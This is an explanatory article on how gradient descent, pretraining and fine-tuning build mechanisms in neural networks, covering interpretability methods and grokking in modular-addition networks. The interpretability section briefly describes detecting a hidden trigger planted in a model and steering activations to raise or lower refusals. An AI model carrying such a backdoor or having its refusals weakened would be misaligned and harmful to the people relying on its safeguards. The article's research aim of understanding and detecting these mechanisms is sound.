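# How training builds mechanisms inside AI models: gradient descent, pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning

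## What training changes in a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. The weights start at random values, and training changes them by small amounts over many steps until the outputs fit the training data well. Everything the finished model can do, from closing a bracket to refusing a dangerous request, relies on computations that training has encoded in its weights.

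Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those computations are. Their findings matter for safety because two models can compute the same answers in different ways on every test, then give different answers on an input that nobody tried.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer takes its input as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector opens the residual stream at its position: a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, leave out a rescaling step and write the stream after layer $L$ as a plain sum:

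$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ holds the starting vectors, and the other terms are what each layer has added. The sum lets researchers work out how much a single component contributed to an output.

The attention term is the combined output of a layer's attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes three short vectors called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and the earlier ones, and turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". An induction head at the second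 "Aunt" reads from "Sally", which makes the model more likely to predict "Sally" next.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry (the original design sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the old length. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. Attention mostly moves information between positions, while MLP layers often transform it or supply stored facts.

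After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

All the matrices in this account consist of weights, which are the same for every prompt. The residual stream, the attention patterns and the logits are activations, temporary numbers that the network computes from the weights and the current input. Training changes the weights. A model can still pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, even though the prompt changes only the activations.

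### One step of gradient descent

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. This number is the loss. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial w}$$

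The factor $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

In a simple case, a model has a single weight $w$ and outputs $w \times x$ for an input $x$. The training data consist of one example, with input 2 and correct output 6, so the right weight is 3. The weight starts at 1 and the loss is the squared error, so the initial output is 2 and the loss is $(2-6)^2 = 16$. The gradient is $2(wx-6)x = 2 \times (-4) \times 2 = -16$, which is negative because a larger weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is $1 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 1.8$, which gives an output of 3.6 and a loss of 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3. The steps have to be small because a learning rate of 0.3 would have moved the weight from 1 to 5.8 and nearly doubled the loss.

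Training a language model applies the same arithmetic to billions of weights at once. In pretraining, the loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Each step uses a small random batch of text, so the path the weights take depends partly on chance.

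### Why the procedure does not fix the algorithm

Barez and colleagues write that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". An engineer chooses the architecture, the data, the loss and the learning rate, but none of these describes the steps the trained network will use to get its answers.

The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on other inputs. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output is $a x_1 + b x_2$. In every training example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, and the correct output is three times their common value. Every pair with $a + b = 3$ then has zero loss. Both weights receive the same gradient at every step, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at $a=1, b=0$ ends at $a=2,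 b=1$, and a run that starts at $a=0, b=1$ ends at $a=1, b=2$. Given a new input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first model returns 2 and the second returns 1, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either answer.

Networks that score alike on ordinary tests can work differently inside. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random start of a small added classifier and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test questions, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged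 from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some copies relied on syntax, while others used something close to a comparison of the words in the two sentences, ignoring their order.

Models that behave alike can use different parts to produce the same behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, with five models of the same architecture that shared one training recipe and differed from one another only in their random seed. The task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, and all six models were right at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the others needed two. The count depends on the threshold for calling a set of heads sufficient; at 0.95, models that differed only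 in seed needed two or three. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, a toy task, and got qualitatively different algorithms from the same training set by making small changes to the settings or the starting weights.

Interpretability research often assumes that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, and Sawant and Krejčí argue that the field would be practically hopeless otherwise. Barez and colleagues report partial support for this assumption, finding that language models trained from different random seeds form largely consistent representations at largely consistent points in training. Training therefore narrows down what a network will compute, often considerably, but researchers still have to examine the network to find out which computation it learned.

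### Features, circuits and mechanisms

A feature is a property of the input or output that the network represents. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Single neurons commonly respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each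 feature to have its own.

A mechanism is a set of components whose joint computation causes a behaviour. Showing that it does requires intervening on those components. A circuit is a mechanism described as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, neurons or features, and its edges are the connections that carry information between them.

### How researchers establish a mechanism

The main methods differ in the claims they can support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort these claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Observation can show that an activation and a behaviour occur together. Intervention can show that changing the activation changes the behaviour on average across the tested prompts. A counterfactual claim is about how the model would have answered one particular prompt if an activation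 had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one, and Joshi and colleagues think interpretability papers often overstep in this way.

The easiest way to start studying how a model comes to refuse harmful requests is with a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on one layer's activations to predict whether the model will refuse. If the probe works, refusal can be decoded from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusals. Later layers may also not use the information. A flexible enough probe can fit noise, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and report the gap in accuracy. These problems matter less when the goal is only detection. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model with a hidden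 trigger, in which a linear detector distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, and using it did not require knowing how the trigger worked.

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a component by removing it. For example, researchers replace the output of one attention head with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and run the model again. If the model stops refusing prompts it refused before, and removing a randomly chosen head has no such effect, then the model needs that head to refuse those prompts. If the refusals continue, that is much weaker evidence that the head plays no role, because transformers often carry the same information along several paths and a model may keep refusing without a head it normally uses.

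Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Researchers record the activations on a harmless request, then run the model on a harmful one of the same form and overwrite a chosen component with its recorded values. They measure how much the replacement changes some feature of the output, such as the gap between the logits of two answers. To find a circuit, they repeat this for single connections across the network. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they overwrite everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) derived separate circuits for variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant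 often failed on another, which suggests that a single circuit for "the task" can combine several mechanisms.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. For refusal, researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, subtract the average over prompts that it answers, and add some multiple of the difference to the residual stream:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{refuses}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{complies})$$

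With a positive $\alpha$ the model tends to refuse more, and with a negative one less. This shows that the direction causally influences refusal under the test conditions, though it may not be the whole mechanism. Other structures that affect refusal may remain undiscovered, and the added vector may shift several features at once or work through a path that ordinary refusals never take. A direction that works on one set of prompts can fail on another, and Joshi and colleagues warn against assuming that it will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal).

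Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need somebody to name the concept first. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vector $h$ from a long list of candidate features $z$, of which only a few may be active at a time. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, $\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, where the columns of the matrix $D$ are the feature directions. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and label it. The method has recovered millions of features from large models, many of them much easier to interpret than neurons. But the features only describe activations, and researchers have to ablate or steer a feature to get evidence that the model uses it. The features also vary between training runs, and a run with a different random seed often finds fewer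 than half of the same ones. A related method replaces a model's MLP layers with sparse features. In a test on an 18-layer transformer, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

Researchers usually run all these tests on one saved copy of the weights, so further training can make the results out of date. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes a language model whose circuit for a task went from two attention heads to three and back to two over the second half of training.

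### Four routes to a new behaviour

A language model can acquire a behaviour in four ways. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning continues gradient descent on example outputs that developers have chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes each one more or less likely according to a reward. In in-context learning, the model adapts to examples or instructions in its prompt, without a training step.

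| Route | Learning signal | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The actual next token, at every position in the corpus | Weights, from a random start | As long as the weights are in use, unless later training alters it |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The tokens of chosen example outputs | Weights, from the pretrained values | The same: across all later prompts, unless further training alters it |
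| Reinforcement learning | A reward for outputs that the model itself has sampled | Weights, usually after some fine-tuning | The same: across all later prompts, unless further training alters it |
| In-context learning | Examples, instructions or other material in the prompt | Activations only | While the material remains in the prompt |

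## How gradient descent builds an algorithm

Researchers have traced an algorithm from random weights to its finished form in only a few networks. The best-understood case is addition modulo a prime number $P$, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face with $P$ hours. If the sum of two numbers is $P$ or more, you subtract $P$, so with $P = 7$, 3 + 6 gives 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task with $P = 113$, worked out how the finished networks get their answers, and then went back through training to see when the algorithm formed.

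### The task and the delay

The network takes $a$, $b$ and an equals sign as input, and must output the sum at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Every training step used the whole training set, so an epoch (one pass through the data) was a single step.

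They used AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and also applies weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at every step, whatever the data. Leaving out the adaptive step sizes, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial w}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues set $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, so decay removed 0.1% of each weight per step. A weight that the loss gave no reason to keep would halve in about 700 steps.

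The network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands more epochs, then climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000. *Grokking* (Power et al., 2022) had reported this kind of delay, and "grokking" became the name for generalisation that happens long after a network has fitted its training data.

### Addition by rotation

The network learned a rule that covers all the pairs. It represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by adding the angles. A network could also fit the training set by storing about 3,800 separate answers.

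The embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting vector, turns $a$ into the cosine and sine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k / P$, and does the same for $b$. The whole number $k$ is a frequency, the number of times the angle $w_k a$ goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to $P$. There are 56 distinct frequencies for $P = 113$, and the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Write $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, so that $\alpha + \beta$ is $w_k(a+b)$. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the standard identities

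$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

These require multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. A fixed weight matrix cannot do this, but an attention head can, because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input. Two of the four heads compute products this way. The other two mostly make the embeddings larger, and Nanda and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of weight decay keeping the embedding matrix small.

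Finally, the output matrices compute a score for every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The cosines and sines of $w_k c$ are constants for each $c$, so the network can store them in its weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo $P$. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of the scores from the network's five frequencies.

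The whole calculation can be done by hand for $P = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 6$. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for $a$, and 0.623 and −0.782 for $b$. The first identity gives $(-0.901)(0.623) - (0.434)(-0.782) = -0.223$ and the second gives 0.975. Those are the cosine and sine of a turn of two units, and 2 is the right answer because $3 + 6 = 9$ is 2 more than 7, although no step subtracted 7. The table shows the scores for every candidate.

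| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum of 1 and 2 | Sum of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

A single frequency already gives the right answer the highest score, but some wrong answers score almost as high. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because every frequency peaks at the right answer, while the scores for a wrong answer vary from one frequency to another. The gap matters more with 113 candidates. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel when added.

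### Evidence that the network works this way

Some of the evidence comes from how well the predicted functions fit the model's logits and activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits across all inputs and candidates. The output matrices read from ten directions in the MLP layer, two per frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the predicted cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explains 93 to 98% of the variance along each direction. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

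A good fit could still miss what drives the answers, so they also tested the effect of deleting parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other did no harm. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

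Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies. Two-layer transformers and networks trained with other primes also used it, although the fit was looser in some of them. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in settings can produce a qualitatively different algorithm on this task, so the result may not hold for every architecture.

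### Progress that the test score hides

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the key frequencies and a constant. It falls once those frequencies alone can give good answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this deletion. A high excluded loss therefore means the network now relies on the rotation algorithm even for pairs it once memorised.

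| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The algorithm forms during the long middle phase, when the ordinary training and test curves barely move. The training curve stays flat as the network shifts from memorised answers to computed ones, because both are correct on the training pairs. On unseen pairs, the memorised part of the network adds errors that outweigh the correct signal. Test accuracy therefore jumps only after the algorithm has formed, once weight decay has removed enough of the memorised part.

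The networks trained from all five seeds finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, then went through the later phases at different times. Nanda and colleagues could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come. Calculating the measures also requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) use a more general measure in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. At various points in training, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden-layer activations, using only the training pairs. In 20 runs with $P = 31$, the training loss varied by less than 8% between steps 4,500 and 12,000, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The new output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network's own did, so the hidden layer held usable features well before the network used them effectively. Their training method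 takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which makes it easier for weights to keep moving while the loss is flat. The result shows that learning can continue through a plateau, though this may happen less readily with ordinary optimisers.

### Why training finds waves, and which ones

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, offer an explanation of why gradient descent finds the rotation solution, based on the structure of the training data. If $a$ is 3, the right answer is always $b$ moved three places round the clock, and every other value of $a$ gives its own shift. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, and waves are the only patterns that all these shifts preserve in this way. (In linear algebra terms, the Fourier waves are the shared eigenvectors of the shift matrices.) Early in training, when the weights are small, the gradient depends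 on the data mainly through these shifts, so each frequency grows or shrinks independently of the others.

Within one neuron, let $u$, $v$ and $z$ be the amounts of a given frequency in its weights from $a$, from $b$ and to the output. Wang and colleagues find that each of the three grows at a rate set by the product of the other two, minus weight decay. In the simplest case, where all three have the same size $m$ and their phases line up, this becomes

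$$\frac{dm}{dt} = C m^2 - \lambda m$$

with $C$ a positive constant. The squared term turns a small lead into a large one. Set $C = 1$, ignore decay, and let two frequencies start at 0.010 and 0.008. By time 90 the first has reached 0.100 and the second only 0.029, so a lead of 25% has become a ratio of 3.5.

The decay term also creates a threshold. If $m$ starts below $\lambda / C$, decay outweighs growth and the frequency dies out. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and one frequency dominated each of the few that grew.

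He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, had already described this competition in terms of waves. They trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons and no attention, using $P = 23$. A neuron's random initial weights contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies, each with its own magnitude and phase. In a trained neuron, the output wave's phase is twice the input wave's. A frequency that starts far from this alignment grows slowly until its phases have rotated into place. The frequency that wins is therefore usually one that started out both large and nearly aligned. He, Wang and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights largely determine the outcome before training begins. This would also explain why Nanda and colleagues' seeds ended up with different frequencies.

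The finished network in this study is less tidy than the transformer. All 11 frequencies appear among the neurons, and each neuron's output includes unwanted terms alongside the correct signal. With enough neurons, the phases spread evenly round the circle and most of those terms cancel. In He and colleagues' idealised analysis, this leaves a peak at the right answer and two false peaks half as high, at $2a$ and $2b$ modulo $P$. The right answer still dominates the output once the weights are large enough.

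Both theories cover two-layer networks that start from small weights, and neither includes an attention layer. He and colleagues' main runs also trained on every possible pair, so there were no unseen pairs to generalise to. These runs show how the waves emerge, but they don't explain the delay in grokking.

### Memorised answers against the general rule

Nanda and colleagues explain the delay by the size of the weights. The network memorises the training pairs first because that solution is easier to reach. The rotation algorithm fits the same pairs with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

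Varma and colleagues developed this idea in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). A circuit is more efficient, in their sense, if it produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, since every added pair is one more answer to store, whereas a general rule costs the same for any number of pairs. There should then be a critical size of training set at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking a network that had generalised and training it further on a set well below the critical size. It went back to memorising, and its test accuracy collapsed. (Other researchers describe the preference for the general rule as a simplicity bias, or measure it with a quantity called the local learning coefficient.)

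Nanda and colleagues' experiments with different amounts of training data fit this account. When trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, their networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50% they grokked, and with 60% or more they generalised immediately. For $P = 53$, where there are far fewer pairs to memorise, a weight decay of 1 was too weak, and the network generalised only when the researchers raised it to 5.

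Still, the memorised part and the general part may not be as separate as this suggests. In a grokking experiment, He et al. trained a network on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. The network first fitted the pairs whose mirror image, $(b, a)$ for $(a, b)$, was also in the training set. Accuracy on the remaining training pairs fell to zero before the network fitted those too. During this stage several frequencies were growing inside each neuron at once, so the memorising network was already a rough version of the final one, which weight decay then refined by removing the weaker frequencies. Nanda et al., by contrast, found that their network did not use the final frequencies during memorisation. The weights also changed differently. They shrank during circuit formation in Nanda et al.'s transformer but kept growing through the first stage of generalisation in He et al.'s two-layer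 network. Since the architecture, the data and the weight decay all differed, each description may be right for its own network.

### Is weight decay necessary?

Nanda and colleagues' networks needed some form of regularization to grok. Without weight decay, the transformer never grokked and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the rotation circuit did not form at all. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, worked in place of weight decay, leading to grokking in all three runs at each of two settings. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not lead to grokking.

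Wang and colleagues got a similar result in a two-layer network. They trained it on 80% of the pairs, a tenth of which had random labels. With no weight decay, the network fitted all the training pairs, including those with random labels, but scored zero on the test pairs. With a decay of 0.0001, it still memorised the random labels but reached close to 100% test accuracy. At 0.0005 it learned the rule and no longer fitted the random labels, and at 0.001 training failed to converge.

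Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied the strength of the decay more finely, with $P = 97$ and 20% of the pairs for training. For a four-layer MLP network trained with plain gradient descent plus momentum, they got these results from three runs per setting, each of up to 400,000 steps:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps | Decay × delay |
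|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | None within the limit | |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Failed to memorise | |

The near-constant product in the last column agrees with a law proposed by Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. It says that, up to a constant factor,

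$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda} \log \frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

where the fraction compares the sum of squared weights after memorisation with the sum after grokking. Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the weights per step, so the delay is the time it needs to shrink them from the larger total to the smaller. Halving the decay should double the wait. By this reckoning, the runs at 0.00001 would have needed more than two million steps, and their failure within 400,000 does not show that they would never have grokked.

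The law fits Manir and Rupa's transformers less well. The mean delay in those models rose from about 35,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.5 to 65,000 at 2, then fell to 24,000 at 5. The law's derivation also assumes networks much wider than those Truong and colleagues trained, though they respond that the weights in their 293 runs shrank almost exactly as predicted. Because the law assumes training with weight decay, it doesn't show whether grokking is possible without it.

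*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that test accuracy can rise late without weight decay, in a much simpler model. Each training example has one weak feature that always gives the correct label and hundreds of noise features unrelated to the label. The model quickly fits much of the training set using chance correlations in the noise. Its weight on the useful feature grows slowly because the feature is weak, so test accuracy rises late. Strong weight decay can prevent the model from reaching the target accuracy. The late rise occurs only if there are fewer noise features than training examples. With more, the noise can fit every training label exactly, leaving no error to push up the useful weight.

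A modular-addition network that memorises its whole training set looks closer to that last case. But *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reported that two-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent on squared error grokked this task without regularisation. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak and colleagues traced other cases without weight decay to instabilities in adaptive optimisers. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these instabilities act as hidden regularisation, though many of their own networks grokked without the instabilities.

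So weight decay is not necessary for grokking in general. It seems to have been the main cause of grokking in the networks that Nanda and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained, which only memorised their training data without it. Those networks used cross-entropy loss, as language models do, while Gromov's used squared error, and this may partly explain the difference.

### What has not carried over to language models

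None of these experiments trained a model on ordinary text, where grokking may be less likely. Nanda and colleagues also trained small transformers on three other tasks, including five-digit addition, and drew new random examples at every step. Training and test loss fell together, without grokking. When they limited the addition task to 700 examples, grokking returned. Pretraining on a very large corpus is closer to the first setup, because most of the text is new to the model.

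Networks still improved suddenly when trained on fresh data. In five-digit addition, the loss for each digit of the answer had its own sharp drop, though one drop was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with another. On a task of predicting repeated sequences, the loss fell sharply as induction heads formed. Abrupt learning is therefore different from grokking, and finding it in a language model is not evidence of grokking.

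The cleanup phase is harder to extend to language models. In modular addition, one compact rule makes every memorised answer redundant, so weight decay can remove them all without increasing the loss. A language model has to recall names and dates that no rule predicts, and there is no reason to expect pretraining to remove those. The competition between frequencies also depends on the symmetry of the task, because the clock-like shifts keep the waves from mixing. Most of language has no such symmetry.

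Nanda and colleagues could define restricted and excluded loss only after reverse-engineering the finished network by hand, and that network had a single circuit for a single task. To warn of a new capability in a large model this way, researchers would need a measure that works before anyone knows which algorithm is forming.

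## Why training settles on one mechanism when several fit

Suppose a network has to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested, and every badly nested string in the training data also has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network that checks the nesting and one that only counts brackets will both reach zero loss. They give different answers for "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but is not properly nested. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained transformers on a task of this sort and found both rules among the trained models.

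Both rules have the same loss, so the loss cannot explain which one a given training run ends with. Researchers have looked for the explanation in the order in which networks learn things, the number of weight settings that implement each rule, and chance differences in the starting weights and data order.

### Simple statistics first

Networks tend to learn simple patterns in their data before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed a version called distributional simplicity bias, which concerns the statistics of the training data. Under this bias, a classifier first uses the average input in each class, then the covariances (how pairs of input values vary together), and only later relationships among three or more values.

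To test it, they trained copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and one on each of three imitations of that set. The crudest imitation was random noise that matched each class's pixel averages and covariances. For about the first 50 training steps, the network trained on this noise classified real photographs as well as the network trained on real ones. Networks trained on the two more realistic imitations, each made by a different kind of image generator, did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

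For a single neuron, Refinetti and colleagues could derive the order of learning by expanding the gradient as a series in the neuron's total input. The first term depends only on the difference between the two class averages, the next brings in the covariances, and the first correction beyond those uses a statistic of four input values at a time.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones, such as pictures of aeroplanes given the pixel averages and covariances of trucks. After about 1,000 steps, one network labelled the altered images as the imitated class more than 40% of the time. Random guessing would do so 10% of the time, and a network that recognised the original objects would do so less often. By the end of training, this rate had often fallen below 10%.

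The same order appears in language models, where the low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and of short sequences. Belrose and colleagues generated one set of artificial text from single-token frequencies and another from pair frequencies. They then measured the loss on each set at saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for single tokens than for pairs, and then rose until about step 1,000 as the models learned other patterns. Changing the random seed had very little effect on these loss curves. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias in image generators.

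The cause may lie partly in the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position*, which calls for a science of training dynamics, that networks may simply learn frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be simple.

The order in which a network learns rules can affect which mechanism it ends up with. If a shortcut based on simple statistics already fits the training data, little error remains to drive further learning. In the bracket task, a network that has learned to count gets almost no gradient from examples it classifies correctly by counting. But the grokking experiments showed that a network can still replace an early solution later in training.

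### From one plateau to the next

Deep linear networks show how the gradient alone can lead a network to learn things in a particular order. These networks have several layers but no non-linear function between them, so the whole network computes only what a single matrix could. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits Saxe and colleagues, among others, with establishing that such networks learn approximations of steadily higher rank, which roughly means that they add one independent pattern at a time.

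A two-layer example shows why. Let the network respond to one pattern in the data with strength $u = ab$, where $a$ is a weight in the first layer and $b$ a weight in the second, and let the correct strength be $s$. With a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-u)^2$ and equal starting weights, very small steps of gradient descent give

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

Growth is slow while $u$ is small, because the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weight. A second pattern with its own two weights follows the same equation. The table shows a network that starts with both strengths at 0.0001 and must learn a strong pattern ($s=4$) and a weak one ($s=1$).

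| Time | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 7.43 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The loss falls steeply, almost levels off between times 2 and 3, and then falls again. At the plateau the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. It started near another saddle point, where all weights are zero. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

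The starting point also affects which of several perfect solutions a linear model reaches. In the earlier example, where the model fits its data whenever $a+b=3$, a run that starts with both weights at zero ends with both at 1.5, because they start equal and change by equal amounts. This solution has the smallest sum of squares, even though the loss doesn't reward small weights.

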